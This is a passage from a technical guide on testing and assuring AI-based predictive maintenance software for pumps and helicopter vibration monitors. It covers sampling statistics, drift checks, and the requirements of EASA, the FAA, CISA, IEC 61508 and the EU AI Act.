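The limit is lower than the rule of three would give, because the sample includes more than a third of the pumps in question. It also depends on how reliably technicians find faults. If they find only 80% of them, the limit after a clean result rises from six faulty pumps to eight.

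The plan's 100 inspections would cost $50,000, half the cost of one $100,000 failure. The operator would have inspected the 40 pumps with alerts anyway, so the random sample adds only $30,000. Spreading the sample over the year would be easier for the workshop, but a fault could begin after a pump's inspection and go uncounted. If 60 inspections at once are too many, finding 30 pumps all sound would still show that at most 13 of the 160 pumps have a fault.

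These results apply to the faults that pumps commonly have. If 15 of the 16 detected faults were worn bearings, the operator would still know almost nothing about how well the software detects a cracked shaft.

### When a repair can wait

To learn whether a faulty bearing would have failed within 60 days, the operator has to leave some pumps running. If it delays a repair and then carries it out on the pumps that survive, the average cost of the delay is

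p × (L − C),

where p is the chance of failure during the delay, and L and C are again the costs of failure and repair. With a 30% chance of failure and a $5,000 repair, the delay costs $4,500 on a pump whose failure costs $20,000, and $28,500 on one whose failure costs $100,000. Ten such tests would cost $45,000 on the cheaper pumps and $285,000 on the others. Operators should therefore run these tests where there is a reliable standby and a failure won't damage other equipment.

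Before the delay begins, the operator should also choose at random which eligible pumps to leave running, commit to keeping their load unchanged, and specify the reading at which staff will stop a pump. Staff have to take readings often enough to stop a pump when it reaches that limit. If an engineer stops a pump early for some other reason, the analyst should record why and treat the outcome as unknown.

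Delaying a repair is unacceptable if a failure could injure someone or release a dangerous substance, if a law or a mandatory maintenance limit requires the repair, or if the fault can develop faster than staff can respond. G-WNSR's bearing failed about four flying hours after its first high reading, so a test that relied on daily readings could have ended in a crash. A standby pump doesn't make the delay safe if it has the same fault or if nobody has tested it recently.

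For such equipment, the operator can repair the machine at once and run the removed part to failure on a rig. This gives an estimate of how long the part could have lasted in service, without endangering anyone. It is only an estimate because removal may disturb the damage and the rig may not reproduce the real loads.

### Checking for drift and updates

A good test result applies to the software, pumps and operating conditions in place during the test. Predictions can start to drift when a plant changes its lubricant or replaces its sensors, and a software update can change every prediction at once. The operator should therefore record the software version with each prediction and avoid combining results from different versions.

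Before switching to a new version, the operator can run it on past cases with teardown results, including cases where the pump was sound. The vendor shouldn't have used these cases for training. The operator can then run both versions on live data but base maintenance only on the old one. Suppose the old version flags 40 pumps, the new one flags 44, and 34 of these pumps are flagged by both. The 34 shared alerts can't show which version is better, so the technicians can focus on the six pumps that only the old version flagged and the ten that only the new version flagged. If five of the six have faults but only one of the ten does, the update has made detection worse. Only random inspections will find faults that both versions miss.

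Between updates, an analyst can compare the number of failures with the number predicted. If the stated probabilities for the pumps left running add up to six failures in a quarter and 12 occur, the software is probably underestimating the risk. If the probabilities were correct and the failures independent, 12 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. Frequent checks need a stricter limit because false alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do when a sound pump is tested repeatedly.

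Failures are too rare to give a quick warning, so the analyst should also watch for changes in the sensor readings and in the number of alerts. Neither measures accuracy, because alerts may rise when the pumps are wearing out and may hold steady even though a sensor has stopped responding. A few extra random inspections after any major change will help distinguish these cases.

Repairs create another difficulty because they can change a machine's normal vibration. In November 2021, after work on G-CIMU's tail rotor, the operator asked the manufacturer to reset the trend analysis. A reset makes sense if the old baseline no longer applies, but it also makes any existing fault part of the new baseline. The reset probably made no difference on G-CIMU, since the sensor couldn't detect that bearing's failure. Generally, though, technicians should inspect a machine before anyone resets its baseline,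 and the analyst should keep the old readings for comparison.

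## What standards and regulators ask for

How much of this testing an operator has to do depends on how it uses the predictions. Regulators generally ask for little evidence when software only adds advice to existing inspections, but much more when it replaces an inspection or acts as a safety system.

Suppose technicians inspect a pump every three months and find 80% of the faults present, and the monitoring software also detects 80%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4% of faults. If the operator cancels the inspections because it has the software, 20% go undetected, although the software is no worse than before. If the software can shut down a gas compressor to prevent an explosion, nobody has time to review its output first.

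| Use of the software | If the software misses a fault | Evidence regulators tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on top of existing inspections | A scheduled inspection may still find it | Reasons to expect the method to work, then records from service |
| Replacing or extending an inspection | It can grow until another check finds it or the part fails | Tests on damaged parts, or service records for the same equipment |
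| Safety function | An accident may follow at once | Numerical failure targets and a controlled development process |

### How EASA grades the evidence

Aviation has the most detailed rules. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Large Rotorcraft* (2022) require a certified vibration monitoring system to provide "a reliable means of early detection" for the failures it covers. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (December 2024) describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that a system meets this requirement. EASA's *Reduction in accidents caused by failures of critical rotor and rotor drive components* explains that the older guidance was not sufficient for certifying systems that help to optimise maintenance.

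The amendment separates three purposes. A system may provide supplementary information only, and its manual must then state that the system brings no safety benefit and replaces no required task. It may satisfy an operating rule that requires monitoring on riskier flights, such as those to offshore platforms. Or it may earn "credit", meaning that the helicopter's safety partly depends on it, for example because it replaces an inspection or makes inspections less frequent.

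For the offshore rule, EASA accepts indirect evidence, such as a computer model of the vibration or good results on another machine. The manufacturer can get approval without alert limits for some parts if experience shows that limits set without data on damaged parts don't work. For credit, the manufacturer needs direct evidence, including service records from the same or a similar helicopter, tests with natural or seeded faults, and trials in which engineers deliberately unbalance or misalign a part.

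The number of direct tests that EASA suggests depends on how bad the failure would be, how complex the application is, and whether it exceeds the standard performance targets:

| Application | Tests for a major failure | Tests for a hazardous failure | Tests for a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, meets the standard targets | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Complex but exceeds the targets, or simple and meets them | 3 | 4 | 5 |
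| Simple and exceeds the targets | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If an independent inspection could find the fault by itself, the application moves down one row. The manufacturer counts tests of how fast the damage grows separately from tests of how reliably the system detects it, so the hardest case may need 14 tests.

These samples are so small that even if a system detected all seven faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. EASA's approach gets more information from each test by recording how far the reading rises, instead of only whether the system gave an alert. Suppose the alert limit is 2, and readings from seven damaged bearings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the readings follow a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of damaged bearings would read below the limit. But seven readings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true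 value could be as high as 1.9, and then about 6% would read below the limit. EASA therefore asks for safety factors and a worst-case calculation in addition to the test results.

For credit, the shortest time between detectable damage and failure should be at least three times the longest interval between data reviews, so that staff have three chances to see the warning. G-WNSR's system did not have this kind of credit, but its tail rotor bearing failed four flying hours after the first high reading, so the rule would have required staff to review the data every 80 minutes. The manufacturer later developed algorithms that would have given just over 16 hours' warning, enough to allow a review every five hours. Having three chances gives less protection if the same cause, such as a badly placed sensor, spoils all of them.

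EASA also sets targets for breakdowns of the monitoring system, such as losing data without warning. If nothing else guards against a catastrophic failure, the target is one such breakdown in a billion flying hours. If there is one independent chance to find the damage, the target relaxes to one in ten million. No operator could confirm either figure from experience, so the manufacturer has to rely on analysis and a strict development process. For the most demanding uses, an ordinary office computer can't be the only machine that processes the data unless its results are checked independently.

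Machine-learning software that combines many indicators to find abnormal behaviour must pass the same tests as a simple limit. If the manufacturer hasn't validated it, operators can't rely on it for credit, even to help decide what to do about a conventional alert. This restriction matters because software that leads an engineer to dismiss a correct alert can do as much harm as software that misses the fault.

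### Checking the system in service

Because the early evidence is thin, EASA asks manufacturers to plan a controlled service introduction, a period after approval in which they check their assumptions on working helicopters. The recommended minimum is eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flying hours. EASA suggests targets such as these:

| Measure | Suggested target |
|---|---|
| Faults on monitored parts that the monitoring identifies | 100% |
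| Alerts that lead to a specific maintenance action | More than 20% |
| Maintenance actions that prove unnecessary | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 fleet flying hours |
| Data reviews with missing data | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Operators' opinion of the system's usability | Consistently positive |

The trial can measure false alerts and missing data fairly well. Five thousand hours would allow at most four unnecessary maintenance actions. The trial measures missed faults much less well, because a small fleet may have no faults in two years, and EASA applies the detection target only if some occur. A fault also counts as identified if a parallel inspection finds it. Even if three faults occurred and the system detected all of them on its own, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%.

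The usability target is the weakest, because G-WNSR's engineers might have rated their charting tool well at any time before it misled them.

Systems that satisfy the offshore rule can go into use before this trial ends. So can systems with credit, unless the manufacturer needs trial data to complete its case. EASA can then grant partial credit, backed by larger safety factors, and extend it later. An industrial operator could do the same by lengthening an inspection interval from three months to four, checking what technicians find, and only then moving to six.

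### Maintenance credit in the United States

The FAA uses "credit" in a similar sense. In *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, Walz (2012) defined it for the FAA as approval for a monitoring application that "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance practices or flight operations. The manufacturer first gets the design approved. Each airline or helicopter operator then needs its own authorisation, which the FAA explains in *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022).

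The FAA's guidance covers practical matters that a test of the algorithm would miss. Operators need a procedure for missing data, which may be to have a technician do the old manual task. They remain responsible even if a contractor runs the monitoring. Whoever uses the data to decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. The manufacturer should give the operator a way to decode all the measurements in engineering units, which would help an engineer who otherwise sees only a score. The system can't substitute for a "required inspection item", a task the operator has designated for a formal inspection.

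Under one provision, operators without the FAA's usual programme for monitoring their own maintenance should have a way to tell the manufacturer and the FAA about any fault that the system was certified to detect but missed, and any fault it reported that a workshop couldn't confirm. These reports provide evidence on both missed faults and false alerts. A plant could require the same of its software vendor and itself. It would need to interpret the workshop results carefully, since "no fault found" doesn't prove an alert false.

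The FAA paid the US Army to document how it gathers the evidence behind credit. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) describes direct and indirect evidence from test rigs, aircraft and teardowns for two kinds of bearing. One is in the swashplate, which passes the pilot's control movements to the main rotor. The Army removes this bearing after 2,250 flying hours because its grease ages, although 90% of such bearings should reach the calculated fatigue life of 15,372 hours.

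A validated monitor might let the Army keep good bearings longer, but it would have to detect failing grease as well as cracks, so tests on notched bearings alone couldn't justify the change. The central requirement, as Prinzinger and Rickmeyer put it, is that the alert come early enough that the damage won't become a failure within the maintenance interval.

EASA no longer recognises MG 15, the FAA's guidance chapter on health monitoring, for certifying vibration-monitoring systems, but the FAA still lists the document that contains it, *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft* (2008), as active. Few systems have replaced important inspections. *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* (Meissner, 2025) found that guidance on replacing manual tasks with condition monitoring was sparse, and that current uses covered only non-critical tasks.

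### Should pilots see the warning?

After the G-WNSR accident, the AAIB recommended that EASA require near real-time analysis of vibration data, with crews able to see any reading above its limit at least before take-off and after landing. EASA rejected the recommendation in its final reply in February 2025. The AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

EASA argued that it is very hard to make vibration monitoring reliable enough to justify telling a pilot to land immediately, and that landing immediately can itself be dangerous. It said designers should instead prevent any failure that would require an immediate landing. Its rulemaking group, which consisted of EASA and all the manufacturers of large helicopters, also thought that requiring alerts before take-off or after landing was unjustified and "potentially counterproductive". The amendment lets manufacturers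 offer such alerts.

The AAIB rated this reply "Not Adequate". It accepted that warnings in flight are difficult and said it had limited its recommendation to helicopters on the ground for that reason. EASA had neither required the alerts nor proposed another way to deal with the problem.

The AAIB has the better argument, because most of EASA's reasoning concerns a warning that the AAIB didn't ask for. The strongest objection to warning crews on the ground is probably the risk of false alerts. If the average flight lasts half an hour, one false alert per 1,000 flying hours would affect one flight in 2,000, and could strand passengers on a platform with no engineer. The real rate might be several times higher, because crews would see alerts that engineers now screen out. A separate, higher limit for cockpit warnings would reduce false alerts but could miss weaker signs of a fault.

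A narrower rule could make near real-time alerts compulsory only for damage that leaves little time between detection and failure, which would have included the damage to G-WNSR's bearing. EASA suggests these alerts for such damage, combined with other precautions.

The AAIB also asked for research into collecting data more often. EASA first agreed, but declined in December 2025 because modern systems already complete a full set of measurements within minutes. The main obstacle to more frequent collection is that these systems need steady flight to take the measurements. The AAIB accepted EASA's answer.

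### CISA's guidance for industrial operators

Operators of pumps and generators outside aviation have much less specific guidance. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, including agencies from Australia, Germany and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override any existing legal duty.

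It includes a fictional operator deciding whether to use AI for predictive maintenance on an industrial generator. The software should detect potential failures 30 days ahead. The operator wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. False alarms should be "rare", and alerts should give staff enough context to act on them.

The example is a useful template, but it would be a poor acceptance test. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, which leaves out missed failures. It also says "rare" without giving a number. The downtime target would eventually reflect missed failures, but chance could easily hide the effect. If a site averages four equally long outages a year, a 25% reduction means three. The site would have three or fewer in 43% of years even if the software did nothing.

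CISA recommends training staff to compare AI output with readings from other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, or with what they observe themselves. An engineer should first check that the model doesn't already use those sensors. Staff should also know what to do if the comparison shows the output is wrong.

CISA also tells operators to learn what false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. In the 1,000-pump fleet, that means comparing about 50 false alerts a month with nine true ones. Few other recommendations in the document would produce a number that an engineer could use when the next alert arrives.

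The guidance also says operators should set thresholds at which they stop using the AI and return to conventional methods, but it leaves the values to them. Thresholds are easy to set for data quality or false alerts, which show up quickly, but hard to set for missed failures, which may take years to accumulate. The fallback also fails if the plant can no longer use the old methods, for example because it has sold its vibration meters and its inspectors have retired.

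The guidance is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", citing their unreliability and tendency to invent plausible answers. A language model could still summarise a pump's history or suggest what to inspect. The boundary between advising and deciding is less clear if the model recommends skipping a safety inspection and a busy engineer approves nearly everything it writes, because the engineer then makes the decision only formally.

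The guidance is less consistent on explanations. It advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, so that people can validate the output, but later says it is an open question whether explainability tools would be adequate for operational technology. The experiments on feature attributions support the later statement. Operators can ask for explanations, but shouldn't accept them in place of test results.

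### Nuclear plants and safety systems

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the UK and Canada jointly published considerations for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise considering how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much it can do without a person. An advisory tool for a cooling-water pump would score low on both, but it would score higher if the plant used it to postpone tests on an emergency pump.

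Online monitoring without modern AI has already replaced some nuclear maintenance. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a method for deciding when pressure transmitters need calibration. Instead of calibrating transmitters on a fixed schedule, plants using the method compare them during operation and calibrate those that have drifted. An engineer can check any result by calibrating the transmitter. The comparison can't reveal drift that all the transmitters share, so plants still need an independent reference occasionally.

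IEC 61508, the main standard for automatic safety functions in industry, sets four safety integrity levels. A protective function that has to act only occasionally must fail on fewer than one in 10 demands at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. By the rule of three, showing that a function meets level 2 by testing alone takes about 300 demands without a failure. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at level 2 and above.

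Maintenance software can affect these figures without being part of the safety system. Take a shutdown valve with a 1% chance each year of developing a hidden fault that would stop it from closing. A common approximation for the average chance that it fails when needed is

λT / 2,

where λ is the yearly rate of hidden faults and T the number of years between tests. With yearly tests, the chance is 0.5%, which meets level 2. If the operator relies on monitoring software and tests only every four years, the chance rises to 2% unless the software finds faults in between. To get back to 0.5%, it has to detect at least 75% of them promptly. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 11 faults, all detected. A site with 100 such valves would need about 11 years to collect them.

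ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers this indirect influence. It distinguishes three cases: AI inside a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI separated well enough that it can't. It also groups AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them. The report describes methods but doesn't set requirements. ISO and IEC intended its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set them.

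DNV, a company that certifies ships and energy equipment, has published recommended practices for data-driven models (DNV-RP-0510) and AI-enabled systems (DNV-RP-0671). Under these practices, the developer or operator states claims about the system and supports each with evidence. A company has to follow them only if a contract or regulator requires it, so a buyer who wants that evidence should make it a term of the purchase contract.

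### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A predictor for pumps in a paper mill is outside this category even if it serves as a safety component, though other parts of the Act may apply.

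Whether maintenance software in a power station or waterworks counts as a safety component under the Act depends on how it is used. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its introductory text describes such components as directly protecting infrastructure or people, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. Software that replaces an inspection meant to prevent a turbine from breaking apart probably qualifies, but software that only suggests an extra bearing inspection probably doesn't, because the plant's alarms, trips and scheduled inspections still protect people if the software fails. Cases in between are open to dispute, especially because the definition includes danger to property.

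Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An operator that buys an advisory tool and then uses its all-clears to cancel safety inspections could take on those duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

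The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provisional agreement doesn't change the law by itself, so an operator should take its deadline from the EU's Official Journal.

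### Testing performance or requiring a person

A plant could satisfy much of this guidance with a reviewer who never catches a mistake. Article 14 requires that the reviewer be able to understand and override the system, but it sets no minimum for how often they should notice a wrong recommendation. CISA lists better safety and reliability among the benefits of keeping people in the decision, without asking operators to measure either. The FAA requires a certified mechanic, but certification tests general knowledge rather than the ability to spot a bad alert.

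Some requirements do test performance, including EASA's rules for credit, the FAA's reports of missed and unconfirmed faults, IEC 61508's failure targets, and CISA's comparison of false positives with the base rate. A separate article of the AI Act also requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions. These requirements mostly measure the equipment or software, but a plant needs to know how well its engineers and the software perform together.

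EASA comes closest to asking for evidence of how well staff check AI predictions. Its performance requirements cover the whole process from the sensor to the repair, including the procedures staff follow after an alert. A manufacturer could meet them more convincingly by giving maintenance staff old cases with known outcomes and counting how many faulty parts they would have left in service. A regulator that wants human oversight to improve safety could require the same count.

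Requiring a person to review predictions still has some value. A named engineer with the authority to stop a machine can act on a strange noise that no sensor recorded, and investigators know whom to ask afterwards. But an operator shouldn't claim that the review lowers risk until it has measured what the reviewer catches.

### An assurance case for a pump monitor

Assurance is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. For an advisory tool, the case can fit on a page. The example below uses the one-year trial on 200 pumps, in which 16 of 40 pumps with alerts had a fault. It also assumes that technicians randomly chose 60 of the pumps without alerts and found no faults in them.

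| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For worn bearings on these 200 pumps, inspecting every pump with an alert, and replacing the bearings that prove faulty, costs less than ignoring the alerts. All existing inspections continue. |
| Evidence | The saved predictions, the 40 inspections after alerts, the 60 random inspections, and the record of failures and routine repairs. |
| Assumptions | The inspection finds nearly all worn bearings. Loads, sensors, lubricant and software version stay the same. At least two of the 16 faulty bearings would otherwise have failed in service. |
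| Conditions for withdrawal | Fewer than four confirmed faults in a batch of 20 alerts, two failures without an alert in one year, or any change to the software or sensors that nobody has retested. |

Forty inspections at $500 each and 16 bearing replacements at $5,000 each cost $100,000, the same as one failure, so the tool saves money if it prevents at least two failures. The trial can't show that it did, because technicians replaced the faulty bearings. Unless rig tests on those bearings settle the question, the case should state its assumption that at least two of them would have failed, so that a reviewer knows which part to challenge.

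The limit of four real faults in 20 alerts allows for chance. If 40% of alerts still concern real faults, only 1.6% of batches would fall below the limit. If the share has dropped to 10%, that figure rises to 87%. With about 40 alerts a year, the operator would complete a batch every six months. The limit of two missed failures is a judgement, and the operator should investigate the first one thoroughly instead of waiting for the second.

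The case should also cover what happens when data are missing. A pump whose sensor has sent no data for a week should appear as "not monitored", never as "healthy". A named engineer should have the authority to withdraw the tool without asking the vendor or the manager who bought it. Withdrawal is easy here because the scheduled inspections never stopped. The software goes back to shadow running while someone finds out what changed.

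The same evidence would not justify cancelling those inspections, because the trial couldn't rule out a few missed faults and provided almost no evidence about cracked shafts. An operator that wants to inspect less often has to write a new claim, list every failure that the inspections now catch, and test the software on each.
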